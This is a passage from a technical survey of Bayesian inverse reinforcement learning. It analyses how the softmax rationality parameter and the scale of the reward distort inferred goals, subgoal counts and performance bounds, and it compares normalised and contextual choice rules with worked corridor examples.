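The capped corridor also exposes a gap in one of Skalse and Abate's arguments. Their definition of robustness requires the assumed model to be able to produce whatever the expert does. They state that robustness carries over to any restricted set of rewards, but their proof assumes that this requirement still holds after the restriction. An expert with C = 1 and β = 1.428 has a permitted reward, yet no permitted reward explains the behaviour at β = 1. A weaker claim does hold, that any permitted reward which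 reproduces the behaviour exactly ranks the policies correctly.

A wrong β can also mislead an observer who uses the spread of the posterior to judge risk. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gives the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient. Anyone planning to use it would first want to know how much worse its policy might be than the best one. The paper's method samples rewards from the posterior, calculates the robot's loss under each, and reports a high percentile of these losses, such as the 95th, with a margin for sampling error.

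Doubling the reward would double the loss, so a bound on the loss means nothing unless the reward's scale is fixed. Brown and Niekum fix it by requiring the absolute values of the reward's weights to add up to 1. A wrong β then can't be offset by a larger or smaller reward, and instead makes the posterior too narrow or too wide.

One test used random grids of 81 cells and a simulated expert who took the best action 80% of the time and a random action otherwise. At β = 50, the reported bound on the loss was often lower than the true loss, because the method counted random steps as strong evidence about the reward and gave too much probability to the wrong rewards. For β above 1 and up to 10, the bound was highly accurate and still tighter than a worst-case calculation. Earlier researchers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations. No value of β fits this expert exactly,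 because it makes serious and minor mistakes equally often. The range that worked also depends on the task and the size of the rewards, so it is not a general recommendation.

The scale of an inferred reward also matters when somebody combines it with another reward or penalty. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent in front of two doors, one hiding gold worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. The expert knows where the tiger is and goes straight to the gold. The agent does not know, but it can listen, at a penalty of 1. If listening always reveals the tiger and there is no discounting, opening a door at random is worth −45 on average, while listening first is worth 9.

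Suppose that an observer assumes a β one hundred times too high and so infers rewards one hundred times too small, 0.1 and −1. If the reward for listening is still −1, the expected reward is −0.45 for guessing and −0.9 for listening first, so the agent opens a door at random without listening. Vuorio and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the inferred rewards to fixed limits, −100 and 10 in this task, before they add a reward for listening. The trade-off between listening and guessing then depends on limits that somebody has to choose instead of on the assumed β.

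A wrong reward scale does direct harm when a researcher reports β as a measure of skill. In the two-player setting of *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, for example, an analyst who assumes payoffs that are five times too large but correct relative to each other will estimate a temperature that is five times too high.

### Fast sampling with very small rewards

Under Theorem 4 of Ramachandran and Amir, the sampling guarantee discussed above, the permitted reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of states, while β stays the same. This makes every expert look almost random and limits how much the observer can learn from a demonstration.

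Let Rmax be the largest permitted reward, positive or negative. Every action value lies within Rmax/(1 − γ) of zero, so no value gap exceeds 2Rmax/(1 − γ). If there are m actions, the softmax probability of any one of them differs from 1/m by a factor of at most exp(2βRmax/(1 − γ)). Two candidate rewards can therefore disagree about the probability of one observed step by at most the square of that factor. After N observed steps, the evidence can have changed the odds between two rewards by a factor of at most

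exp(4βN Rmax/(1 − γ))

If Rmax is proportional to 1/N, this limit is the same for every N. With 1,000 states, each step can count for only a hundredth as much as with ten, so one observation per state is subject to the same limit in both cases.

The same expression appears in the theorem's bound on the number of sampling steps. The sampler moves through the possible rewards in small steps and can get stuck if a deep valley separates two peaks of the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir use an earlier theorem by Applegate and Kannan, in which the number of steps grows exponentially with the permitted depth of such valleys. Small rewards keep the valleys shallow, but they also keep the posterior within a fixed factor of the uniform prior, so the conditions that guarantee fast sampling also limit how much can be learned from the demonstrations.

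The proof also implicitly assumes that there are at most N observed steps when it bounds a sum over them, a restriction missing from the theorem. For longer demonstrations, the rewards would have to shrink in proportion to the number of steps instead.

Ramachandran and Amir's defence was that one can multiply the average reward back up afterwards without changing the best policy. We can test this in the corridor with the walk right, left, right, right from cell 3, where the goal is initially equally likely to be cell 5 or cell 1. At C = 1 and β = 1, the posterior probability of cell 5 was about 95%. Adding 95 cells elsewhere that are unrelated to the walk brings N to 100. If the permitted reward is 1/N, C falls to 0.01 and the posterior probability of cell 5 drops to 50.8%.

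This can change the policy too. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the best policy for the average reward under the posterior. At C = 1, the average reward is about 0.95 in cell 5 and 0.05 in cell 1. An agent that starts in cell 1 can expect about 6.3 if it walks to cell 5 and 0.5 if it stays, so it should leave. With the small rewards, multiplied back up by 100, the averages are 0.508 and 0.492. Leaving is now worth 3.8 and staying 4.9, so the agent stays in cell 1. Multiplying the rewards afterwards cannot undo this. Setting β to 100 from the start would avoid the problem but lose the guarantee.

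Another problem with very small rewards is that a tiny error in measuring the expert's behaviour could reverse the inferred goal. At C = 0.01, for example, the expert steps right from cell 3 with probability 0.504 if the goal is cell 5 and 0.496 if it is cell 1. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous model has this weakness near a reward of zero. They discuss excluding rewards below some minimum size as one remedy, but Theorem 4 requires the opposite.

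### What errors reveal

An expert who never makes a mistake provides no evidence about the size of the reward. If β is known, a softmax expert's mistakes do provide evidence, because the expert makes fewer of them when the options differ more in reward.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove that a softmax expert's choices can fully determine a reward when a perfect expert's choices reveal nothing about it. Their example has one state and two actions. The first action gives a reward of θ, a positive whole number, and the second gives nothing. A perfect expert always takes the first action, whatever the value of θ. A softmax expert with β = 1 takes it with probability 0.731 if θ = 1, 0.881 if θ = 2 and 0.953 if θ = 3, so with enough observations, the frequency of the first action determines θ exactly.

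The size of θ may matter later even if it doesn't affect the best action now. In a simplified version of another of their examples, an agent must choose between a guaranteed 0 and a gamble that pays θ with probability 2/7 and loses 1 otherwise. The gamble is worth 1/7 on average if θ = 3 and −1/7 if θ = 2. An agent that learned from the perfect expert could not determine whether to take it.

Chan and colleagues found the same advantage in simulations of random tasks with ten states and 64 possible rewards. They inferred the reward more accurately from 30 steps of a softmax expert with β = 10 than from 30 steps of a perfect one. Six of the seven other kinds of irrationality they tried, including short-sightedness and optimism, also allowed more accurate inference than perfect behavior did, at their best settings. More extreme settings often made inference worse.

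A softmax expert's choices are most useful for estimating the gap in value between two actions when the expert makes some mistakes, but not many. Suppose an observer sees 100 choices between the same two actions and estimates the gap from the log-odds. If the expert is right 90% of the time, the standard error is about 15% of the gap. If the expert is right 55% of the time, the standard error is about as large as the gap. If the expert is right 99.9% of the time, the sample will probably contain no mistakes, so the observer can conclude only that the gap is large. The standard error is smallest relative to the gap when the expert is right about 92% of the time.

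All of this assumes that the observer knows β. An observer who doesn't can infer only the product βθ from the frequencies in Chan and colleagues' one-state example. In a task with several states, however, mistakes still reveal how much worse one mistake is than another. In the corridor, the log-odds of stepping right are 2.35 times as large in cell 3 as in cell 1, whatever β and C are, so the observer can conclude that a wrong step in cell 3 is 2.35 times as bad. A perfect expert's behaviour would never show this. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues point out that when people compare pairs of trajectories, their softmax errors reveal how much better one trajectory is, whereas error-free comparisons would reveal only which is better.

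How much an observer can learn from people's mistakes depends on how accurately it models the way they make them. In one of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a short-sighted planner heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to enter the plan. An observer who assumes the softmax rule concludes that the nearby reward is almost as valuable as the distant one. Wrong inferences like this sometimes left the observer worse off than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior.

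## How reward scale distorts the inferred goal

Suppose an observer fixes β at 1 and must choose the goal reward C before seeing any demonstrations. Nothing in the task favors 0.1, 1 or 10, but the choice affects how certain the observer becomes about the goal, how many goals it infers and where it places them.

### Certainty about the goal

In the five-cell corridor, let the goal be cell 1 or cell 5 with equal probability. The observer sees ten separate steps from cell 3, nine to the right and one to the left. Cell 3 is two steps from either end, so the value gap is 1.539C for both goals. Each step right is exp(1.539C) times more probable if the goal is cell 5 than if it is cell 1, and the step left is less probable by the same factor. The step left cancels one of the steps right, which leaves eight:

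odds of cell 5 against cell 1 = exp(8 × 1.539C) = exp(12.31C)

The odds are 3.4 to 1 at C = 0.1, about 220,000 to 1 at C = 1, and about 3 × 10⁵³ to 1 at C = 10.

The value of C that best fits nine right steps in ten is 1.43, which gives odds of 43 million to 1 that the goal is cell 5 rather than cell 1. An observer who assumes C = 0.1 therefore ignores most of the evidence, and one who assumes C = 10 greatly exaggerates it. The exaggeration shows in how poorly C = 10 fits the steps, not in the odds alone. If the goal is cell 5, the ten steps have a probability of 0.03 at C = 1 but only 0.0000002 at C = 10, because the larger reward makes even one slip almost impossible. Of the three rewards (0.1, 1 and 10), C = 10 fits worst but gives the most confident conclusion, because the steps would include nine slips if the goal were cell 1, which is far less probable still.

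Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) study the same problem in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* by varying β with the reward's scale fixed, which has the same effect as varying C. At β = 0, a single observed choice leaves the prior unchanged. As β grows, the posterior concentrates on rewards under which that choice was the best option. If the choice was a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially with β. In their simulated grid worlds, assuming too high a β gave worse results than assuming too low a one, so they advise erring on the low side.

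### A slip or a new goal

In the subgoal model of Michini and How, the observer also has to decide how many goals there are. Suppose it has already assigned 20 actions to a goal in cell 5, the concentration η is 1, and the expert now steps left from cell 3. The sampler compares two explanations. The weight of the existing goal is the number of actions already assigned to it times the softmax probability of the step:

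20 × 1 / (1 + exp(1.539C))

The weight of a new goal is η times the probability of the step, averaged over the prior on goals. If the new goal is equally likely to be cell 1 or cell 5, the two softmax probabilities add up to 1 by symmetry, so their average is ½ for any value of C.

At C = 1, the step has a probability of 0.177 under the existing goal. The existing goal has a weight of 20 × 0.177 = 3.53 and a new goal has a weight of 0.5, so the sampler favors treating the step as a slip by about 7 to 1. At C = 10, the probability falls to 0.00000021 and the existing goal's weight falls to 0.0000041, so the sampler favors a new goal by about 120,000 to 1. The favored explanation changes at C ≈ 2.4. At C = 10, the existing goal would need about 2.4 million assigned actions, instead of 20, for the two explanations to be equally likely.

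A small reward causes the opposite error. Suppose the expert has two goals, and the sampler has correctly assigned 20 steps to cell 5 and 10 to cell 1. For the next leftward step from cell 3, the weights at C = 1 are 3.53 for cell 5 and 8.23 for cell 1, which favours the correct group. At C = 0.1, they are 9.23 and 5.38, and the step more often joins the wrong group because that group is larger.

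Michini and How suggest using η to control the number of groups. To offset C = 10 in the example above, η would have to be below 1/120,000, and a state with a different value gap would need a different correction. Šošić and colleagues similarly describe β as a parameter that trades off purposeful behaviour against random decisions and so determines how finely the model divides a task. They also point out that the restaurant process ignores the order of the actions, so a step left in the middle of a long run of steps right looks no more like a slip than one at the start of a long run of steps left.

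In *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Park, Noseworthy and colleagues adapted the subgoal model to robots that handle tools. They set the goal reward C to 1 and keep β as a separate measure of confidence. They warn that dividing a demonstration into more subtasks increases overfitting, as when a model assigns every slip its own goal. Setting C to 1 makes β easier to compare between studies of the same task, but the value gap still depends on the distance to the goal and the layout of the environment.

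### Near and distant goals

In a longer corridor with the goal at one end, an expert d steps away can reach it in d ticks by stepping towards it, or in d + 2 ticks by first stepping away. The gap is

10C × 0.9^d − 10C × 0.9^(d+2) = 1.9C × 0.9^d

At C = 1, the model gives the expert a probability of 0.823 of stepping the right way from two steps away from the goal, and 0.557 from twenty. The probability falls because discounting shrinks the benefit of arriving two ticks sooner, even though choosing a direction in a corridor is no harder from further away. Multiplying C by 10 has almost exactly the same effect on this probability as moving the expert 22 steps closer.

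This makes nearby goals look more likely. Suppose the corridor forks just to the right of the expert, and the goal is in one of two dead ends beyond the fork, 2 or 20 steps away. A flawless expert would step right in either case, so the step would carry no information about the goal's location. Under the softmax rule, ten separate steps right from this position favour the near goal by (0.823/0.557)¹⁰, or about 49 to 1. The effect of one slip among the ten depends heavily on C.

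| Goal reward C | Odds after ten steps right | Odds after nine steps right and one left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 to 1 for the near goal | 1.6 to 1 for the near goal |
| 1 | 49 to 1 for the near goal | 13 to 1 for the near goal |
| 10 | 2.6 to 1 for the near goal | 190,000 to 1 for the distant goal |

At C = 0.1, the expert looks almost random whichever goal it has, and at C = 10 it looks fairly reliable even from twenty steps away, so ten correct steps reveal little about distance in either case. But at C = 10 a mistake is almost impossible two steps from the goal and happens 9% of the time twenty steps away, so a single mistake shifts the inference from the nearer goal to the farther one. Increasing the reward can therefore change which goal the observer infers, as well as how sure it is.

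The fork is also a counterexample to Proposition 1 of Ghosal and colleagues, which they use to argue for low values of β. According to the proposition, if the human is flawless, the true reward maximises the likelihood at every finite β. The proof leaves out the softmax denominator, as Ramachandran and Amir's posterior did. A flawless expert heading for the distant dead end would take ten steps right, yet at β = 1 and C = 1 the near dead end would still be 49 times more probable. Raising C to 100 would bring the odds to almost exactly 1 to 1. Ghosal and colleagues' simulations still support caution about high values of β, but low values can also distort the inferred goal.

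The strength of the preference for nearby goals depends on the discount factor. With C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the value Michini and How used, the probability of a step in the right direction falls only from 0.875 when the goal is two steps away to 0.836 when it is twenty steps away.

Without discounting, the preference can disappear. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015) describes a subgoal model in which every action costs 2, reaching the destination earns 100 and γ is 1. In a corridor, a step the wrong way wastes two actions, so it costs 4 at any distance from the destination. At β = 1, the expert therefore steps the right way 98% of the time. Raising the final reward from 100 to 1,000 would not change this, because the expert collects it either way. Doubling the cost of each action, however, would double the value gap between the two directions.

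### Walls, corners and passages

Šošić and colleagues trace both the preference for nearby goals and a second effect, which comes from the layout of the environment, to one formula. Their Equation 6 writes the value of an action, given a goal g, as

Q*(s,a | g) = R_g(s) + γ E[ C ρ(g | s′) ]

Here R_g(s) is the reward in the current state, s′ is the next state, and E averages over the states the action may lead to. The term ρ(g | s′) is the expected number of visits to the goal from s′ onwards under the best policy for reaching it, where a visit after t ticks counts as γᵗ. In the original corridor, a step right from cell 3 leads to cell 4. From there, the visits to cell 5 add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so the value of stepping right is 0.9 × 9C = 8.1C. After a step left, the visits add up to 7.29, so the value is 6.561C.

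Only the first move depends on the action. After that, how often the agent visits the goal depends on the environment and the best policy. Šošić and colleagues conclude that action values are large if the agent can reach the goal quickly or tends to visit it often. Corners and border cells are hard to leave, and the agent often passes through states that connect regions, so goals in these places have large action values whatever the expert intended.

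A large value does not make an action more probable if the alternatives have equally large values. Šošić and colleagues overlook this in their most extreme example, an environment that drives the agent to the same final state whatever it does. They write that this state would have a high likelihood as a goal, but all actions would have the same value, so the softmax rule would give them equal probability.

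In less extreme cases, the layout does affect the value gaps. The expected number of visits is the average discount up to the first arrival at the goal, multiplied by the discounted number of visits from that arrival onwards. The second factor is the same for every action, so it multiplies the value gap just as C does. If the goal is at an end of the corridor, the agent can stay there by walking into the wall, and its visits add up to 10. If the goal is in the middle, the agent must step off and come back, so it visits the goal only every second tick, and its visits add up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + … = 5.26. The end wall therefore has the same effect on the value gaps as a goal reward 1.9 times as large.

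Suppose an expert in a long corridor takes ten steps right and the recording stops six cells short of the wall. With C = 1, the softmax rule gives the following likelihoods to goals from that point onwards, relative to a goal in the cell where the recording stops.

| Cells beyond the end of the recording | Relative likelihood of the goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
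| 4 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 6 (at the wall) | 1.02 |

A flawless expert would take the same ten steps for any of these goals, yet the likelihood falls steadily with distance and then jumps by a factor of 2.5 at the wall.

Šošić and colleagues show the same pattern in two dimensions in their Figure 6. The observer sees a simple upward path across a grid and must explain it by a single goal, with all goals equally likely at the start. The figure shows the softmax posterior for several values of β. The probability is high along the upper border, in the corners and around the end of the path. They had expected it to lie in the upper part of the grid around the line of travel and to fade smoothly to either side, faster for a more trusted expert. They attribute the high probability along the border and in the corners to the agent's collisions with the walls, and the high probability around the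 end of the path to the preference for nearby goals. In a second layout, walls divide part of the grid into corridors. Any goal in the three right-hand corridors would explain the path equally well, but the added walls strongly affect the softmax posterior.

The figure shows the effect clearly but does not measure it. Each panel has its own colour scale, and the results are judged against the researchers' intuition about where the goal should be. Some probability to the sides is reasonable, because an agent that can move diagonally may go straight up first and still take a shortest route to a goal off to one side. The result also depends on the available actions. The researchers' grid has eight directions of travel but no action for staying put, whereas Michini and How's grid included that action. In the corridor, it would let the agent stay at a goal in the middle, so its visits would add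 up to 10 there too, and the wall would lose its advantage. Ending the task on arrival would also remove the wall's advantage, because every goal would then count as one visit.

### When the distortion matters less

Šošić and colleagues say that these properties matter less for predicting the expert's actions than for locating its goals. In the corridor, the expert should mostly step right along the recorded route under all seven goals in the table, so an observer hardly needs to know which goal is correct to predict that part of the walk. The predictions differ only beyond the end of the recording, where the expert should keep returning to the last recorded cell if that is its goal, or continue for another six cells if its goal is the wall.

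A preference for nearby goals can also be right. If a recording runs until the person completes the task, it probably ends at the goal. Michini and How make a stronger version of this assumption by restricting possible subgoals to visited states, which rules out the wall in the corridor example. Šošić and colleagues object that a recording may stop before the expert reaches the goal. They add that one distant goal can sometimes explain several pieces of behaviour that would otherwise each need a separate goal.

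They argue that an observer who expects nearby goals should put that expectation in the prior. The assumption belongs there because a prior counts only once. In the forked corridor, the softmax preference for the near goal is 49 to 1 after ten steps right and about 2,400 to 1 after twenty, although the extra steps provide no new evidence about how far the expert meant to go. A prior also stays the same when C changes.

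### A softmax model from 2026

Some models of experts who change their minds still use the softmax rule. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) proposes a method called PRISM, which gives the expert a fixed number K of intentions, each with its own reward function. A small neural network assigns each intention a weight based on the trajectory so far. PRISM multiplies this weight by the softmax probability of the observed action under that intention, much as Michini and How's sampler multiplies the size of a group by a softmax probability.

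PRISM fixes β at 1 and leaves the size of the rewards free. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) makes the same choice in a maximum-entropy model because of the ambiguity between β and the reward's scale. Fixing β alone is only a choice of units, but fixing both β and C is an assumption about the expert's competence.

PRISM finds the rewards with a method from *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Werling and colleagues, 2020). The method sets the value gap between two actions equal to their observed log-odds and works out rewards that produce these gaps, so nobody has to choose C. But the log-odds are infinite if the expert never takes one of the actions, so Kalweit and colleagues suggest adding a small number ε to probabilities of zero. With two actions, an ε of 0.001 gives a gap of about 6.9 and 0.000001 gives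 about 13.8, so the programmer still sets the scale for unobserved actions by choosing ε.

Fitting the reward's size removes the distortion caused by an arbitrary C, but it does not determine the number of goals, because an extra intention can always account for some odd steps. Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM on recordings of ten thirsty mice in a maze with 127 locations. The log-likelihood of held-out data rose from −0.87 with one intention to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. They chose three, which they could identify as seeking water, going home and exploring. On recordings of people operating a robot arm, the fit also kept improving up to six intentions, the most they tried. They showed results for four because with more than four the segments became too short to interpret. They acknowledge that too many intentions break trajectories into segments that nobody can label. For the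 mice, they also added penalties for rapid switching, which address the problem of order that Šošić and colleagues found in the restaurant process.

*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) first groups trajectories by how similar the movements are, using a neural network trained without labels, and only then infers a reward for each group. Because the method doesn't use a reward likelihood to count goals, the assumed size of a reward cannot create or merge groups. It grouped trajectories more accurately than an earlier method, Ess-InfoGAIL, which needs the number of groups specified in advance. But it assigns each whole trajectory to a single group, so it cannot show whether one odd step in the middle of a walk is a slip or a change of goal.

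## Rescaling action values within each state

To stop the choice of C from affecting how competent the expert looks, Šošić and colleagues rescale the action values before the softmax rule uses them. For each state and each candidate goal, the observer subtracts the value of the worst action from every action value, then divides by the range, which is the difference between the best value and the worst:

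Q•(s,a) = (Q*(s,a) − Q_min(s)) / (Q_max(s) − Q_min(s))

The worst action now scores 0, the best scores 1 and the others fall in between. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β Q•), as in the ordinary rule but with scores in place of values. If all the actions in a state have the same value, the range is 0 and the formula divides by 0. Every action is then given the same arbitrary score, which cancels and leaves them equally likely.

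In cell 3 of the corridor, the values 8.1C and 6.561C become 1 and 0 for any positive C.

### Why the units cancel

Suppose the reward changes from R to xR + y, with x positive, in a task that never ends. Every action value is then multiplied by x and raised by the same amount, k = y/(1 − γ). The best and worst actions stay the same, and their values become xQ_max + k and xQ_min + k. The top of the fraction changes to

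(xQ* + k) − (xQ_min + k) = x(Q* − Q_min)

and the bottom changes to

(xQ_max + k) − (xQ_min + k) = x(Q_max − Q_min)

The factor x cancels, so every score stays the same. If the actions were tied under R, they are still tied under xR + y. Affine transformations of the reward therefore don't change the predicted choices.

Only the division matters in this proof. Adding a constant to every action value in a state leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, and Skalse and Abate show that no other change does. Subtracting the worst value therefore only puts the scores between 0 and 1. An observer could get the same predictions from the ordinary softmax rule by dividing β by the range in each state. With C = 1 and a normalised β of 2.197, the equivalent ordinary β is 1.43 in cell 3 and 3.35 in cell 1, where a wrong step loses less value.

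Tasks that end are again an exception, unless the constant continues after the end. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) makes the same exception when it proves a similar invariance for a method of training agents. When a constant changes the best policy, it also changes the choice probabilities under the normalised rule. In the building with a two-step and a four-step route to the exit, the rule gives each route a probability of 0.5 when the reward per step is 0. With β = 2.197, a reward of −1 per step raises the probability of the short route to 0.9, and a reward of +1 lowers it to 0.1.

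### What β measures after rescaling

Under the normalised rule, the best action in a state is always exp(β) times as likely as the worst. Šošić and colleagues point out that an observer can therefore choose this ratio first and set β to its logarithm. With β = log 9 ≈ 2.197, an expert with two actions picks the better one 90% of the time in every state, regardless of the distance from the goal or the units of reward.

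With more than two actions, the ratio no longer determines how often the expert is right. If there are eight actions and β = log 9, the expert chooses the best one with probability at most 9/16, or 0.56, which occurs when the other seven are equally bad. If the eight values are evenly spaced, the probability drops to 0.29. For the expert to be right 90% of the time against seven equally bad alternatives, the observer would need to set β = log 63 ≈ 4.14.

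The probability of each best action at a given β also depends on the layout of the task. On an open grid with eight directions of travel and no slipping, a goal several cells straight ahead makes three directions equally good, because a diagonal step forward also brings the goal one tick closer. With γ = 0.9 and β = log 9, each of the three has a probability of 0.25. If the goal lies exactly on a diagonal, only one direction is best, and its probability is 0.46. So an observer with a definite belief about the expert's success rate still has to examine the actions in each state before choosing β, but no longer has to consider the size of the reward.

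### Slips and distant goals again

Rescaling makes the choice between a slip and a new goal independent of C. Suppose, as before, that the sampler has assigned 20 actions to a goal in cell 5, that η is 1, and that the expert steps left from cell 3. With β = log 9, the step has a probability of 0.1 under the existing goal, which gives that goal a weight of 20 × 0.1 = 2. A new goal still has a weight of 0.5, so a slip is four times as probable as a new goal. Under the ordinary rule, the more probable explanation changed between C = 1 and C = 10.

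The answer still depends on β and on the size of the group. With only four actions assigned to cell 5, the existing goal would have a weight of 0.4 and the sampler would favour a new one. With 20 actions, the sampler would favour a new goal if the observer assumed that the expert was right more than 97.5% of the time.

Rescaling also removes the preference for nearby goals in a corridor. In the fork with dead ends 2 and 20 steps away, ten steps to the right have a probability of 0.9¹⁰ under either goal, so the odds remain 1 to 1. A slip among the ten doesn't change the odds. The wall no longer has an advantage either, because the extra visits it allows had the same effect as a larger C, and rescaling cancels both. The rescaled values depend only on how long each action would delay arrival, relative to the longest delay among the available actions.

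### Tests of the rule

Figure 6 of Šošić and colleagues' paper also shows the posterior for the upward path under the normalised rule. The high probabilities in the corners, along the border and around the end of the path are lower, and a substantial part of the probability lies further ahead, where the path would have continued. In the layout with added walls, the normalised rule correctly gives high probability to every cell in the three right-hand corridors. This is the only comparison in the paper that changes just the choice rule, and it relies entirely on visual inspection of the plots.

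The paper's numerical tests change the partitioning model at the same time. Šošić and colleagues replaced the ordinary Chinese restaurant process with one that links each item to another, favouring nearby items. Items connected by a chain of links share a subgoal. One version links nearby states, and another links actions close together in time, so that a single odd step in a long run tends to get the same subgoal as the steps around it.

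They tested the version for states on random environments with 100 states and 10 actions. Depending on the setting, either a few or many of the states had random rewards between 0 and 1. The simulated expert took the best action 90% of the time and a random worse one otherwise, and the algorithms saw only the states it visited. They measured how much less reward the learned policy earned than the best policy, averaged over 100 runs. When rewards were sparse, both the new model and Michini and How's did much better than standard IRL algorithms. When rewards were dense, Michini and How's model did much worse than it had with sparse rewards, but the new one still beat all the others.

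This expert suits the normalised rule because it errs at the same rate in every state, however much is at stake. An expert that was more careful to avoid serious mistakes would have been a harder test. The paper attributes the differences between the subgoal models to how they use information about nearby states.

For the robot test, people guided a KUKA robot arm by hand through eight tasks. The researchers manually divided the recordings into segments and treated the end of each as the true subgoal. Compared with Michini and How's model, the version of their model that links actions in time reduced the distance between true and inferred subgoals by more than 70% on average. In most tasks, its typical error was about 1 cm, the width of a grid cell. But both models considered only visited positions as possible subgoals. This excluded the distant, unvisited goals that the normalised rule handles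 better in Figure 6, so the test was unlikely to reveal the main advantage of rescaling.

Šošić and colleagues credit the improvement to both the new choice rule and the new partitioning. They may be right, but they never ran the new partitioning with the ordinary softmax rule, so we cannot tell from their figures how much the rescaling contributed.

### Small stakes and exact ties

The normalised rule makes the expert equally consistent in trivial and vital choices. Suppose a driver chooses between two lanes worth 10 and 9.999, and later between braking, worth 10, and hitting a lorry, worth −1,000. Under this rule with β = log 9, the driver makes the wrong choice 10% of the time in both cases. Experiments can test whether people take more care when more is at stake, but few observers would rule that out in advance.

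The rule also discards the information in the expert's mistakes. In Chan and colleagues' one-state example, the frequency of a softmax expert's mistakes revealed the reward θ. Under the normalised rule with β = log 9, the expert would take the reward 90% of the time for every positive θ. When a state has only two actions, choices can show which is better but not by how much. In the corridor, a reward of 1 in cell 5 predicts the same behaviour as a reward of 1 in cell 5 and 0.5 in cell 4, because the best step is to the right in both cases. The ordinary rule would predict different behaviour for the two. With three or more actions, the expert's choices still show where the middle ones lie between the best and the worst.

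This loss is fairly harmless for finding subgoals. Every candidate in the subgoal model is a single goal with the same reward C, so the observer doesn't need to infer the reward's size. The loss is more serious when the observer needs to know how the expert would trade one good against another.

The normalised rule also has a problem near ties. Under the ordinary rule, the probability of choosing the initially better of two actions falls smoothly towards 50% as the gap between their values shrinks to zero. Under the normalised rule, that probability stays at 90% until the gap is exactly zero, jumps to 50%, and jumps again to 10% once the other action is slightly better. Skalse and Abate's continuity result, described earlier, implies that any useful rule that ignores the size of the reward must jump somewhere.

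Exact ties are common in simple environments. If the goal is in the middle of a corridor and the expert is standing on it, stepping left and stepping right have the same value. If the two values are calculated separately, rounding may make them differ by 0.000000000001, and the normalised rule turns that difference into a 9-to-1 preference. A programmer can treat values within a fixed tolerance as equal, but the tolerance is an amount of reward, so the units matter again when rewards are very small.

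### How other actions affect a comparison

Suppose two actions have values of 1.0 and 0.9. Rescaling gives them scores of 1 and 0, so with β = log 9 the better one is 9 times as likely. If a third action worth 0 is added, the scores become 1, 0.9 and 0, and the odds between the original two fall to 9^0.1, or 1.25 to 1. The best action's probability drops from 90% to 52%, although the expert picks the third action only 6% of the time. If the third action were worth −9, the odds between the original two would be 1.02 to 1.

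Only a new best or worst action has this effect, because the rule depends on the range. Adding an option to stand still in cell 3 of the corridor leaves the odds of right against left at 9 to 1, since its value lies between theirs. Rescaling removes the arbitrary choice of reward units, but it makes the predictions depend on which actions the modeler lists. For example, including the action of jumping off a bridge widens the range so much that a pedestrian looks almost indifferent between two routes home.

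Under Luce's choice axiom, the relative odds of choosing between two actions don't depend on which other actions are available. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the ordinary softmax rule always has it. Pitis suggests testing for it by checking whether the log-odds between two actions change as others are added or removed. The property makes most sense when the actions are separate. A designer can then add or remove actions without recalibrating the preferences among the rest.

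Independence is a poor assumption when some actions are near-copies of others, like the ten paraphrased replies that together took 91% of the probability. The normalised rule does not help, because copies have equal values and so equal scores, and each still receives its own share of the probability. For the same reason, the three equally good directions on the grid each had a probability of only 0.25.

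As a remedy, Pitis discusses McFadden's nested logit, which sorts similar actions into groups called nests. One softmax rule chooses a nest, and another chooses an action within it. The consistency parameter between nests, μ, can be smaller than the one within a nest, β. A nest of n equally good copies then counts as n^(μ/β) actions instead of n. If μ is a quarter of β, the ten paraphrases count as 1.8 replies and receive 64% of the probability. This method still requires someone to decide which actions are similar.

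People do not always satisfy independence either. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos (2025), in *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, asked 98 people to learn the values of three options and report them before making any choices. The reported values already depended on the context in which people had learned them.

There is also some evidence that people rescale by the range. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Palminteri and Kahnt, 2023) applied the same formula to rewards instead of action values. In its experiments, people learned what options paid in groups of two or three, and later chose between options from different groups. An option that paid 50 on average scores 1 in a group ranging from 14 to 50, and 0.5 in a group ranging from 14 to 86. People chose it less often if they had learned about it in the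 wider group, even though the payoff was the same.

People's choices only partly matched this rescaling. They still chose options that paid 86 more often than options that paid 50, although both were the best in their groups and so score 1. They also treated middling options as hardly better than the worst. The range in these experiments came from rewards that people had recently seen, whereas Šošić and colleagues take it from the values of the actions currently available.

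### Contextual utility

Economists have a related rule for choices between lotteries. Wilcox (2011) developed it in *Stochastically More Risk Averse* because the ordinary softmax rule can predict that a more risk-averse person is less likely to choose the safe option. Suppose two people choose between a sure £100 and an even chance of £50 or £150. The first has a utility of 2√z for an amount z, and the second, who is more risk-averse, has a utility of ln z. Both are standard forms. The utility of the sure amount exceeds the expected utility of the gamble by 0.68 for the first person and by 0.14 for the second. At β = 1, the ordinary rule therefore predicts that the first person chooses the sure amount 66% of the time and the second 54%.

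Wilcox's "contextual utility" divides the difference between the lotteries by the range of utilities among the possible outcomes:

log-odds of S against T = β (V(S) − V(T)) / (u_max − u_min)

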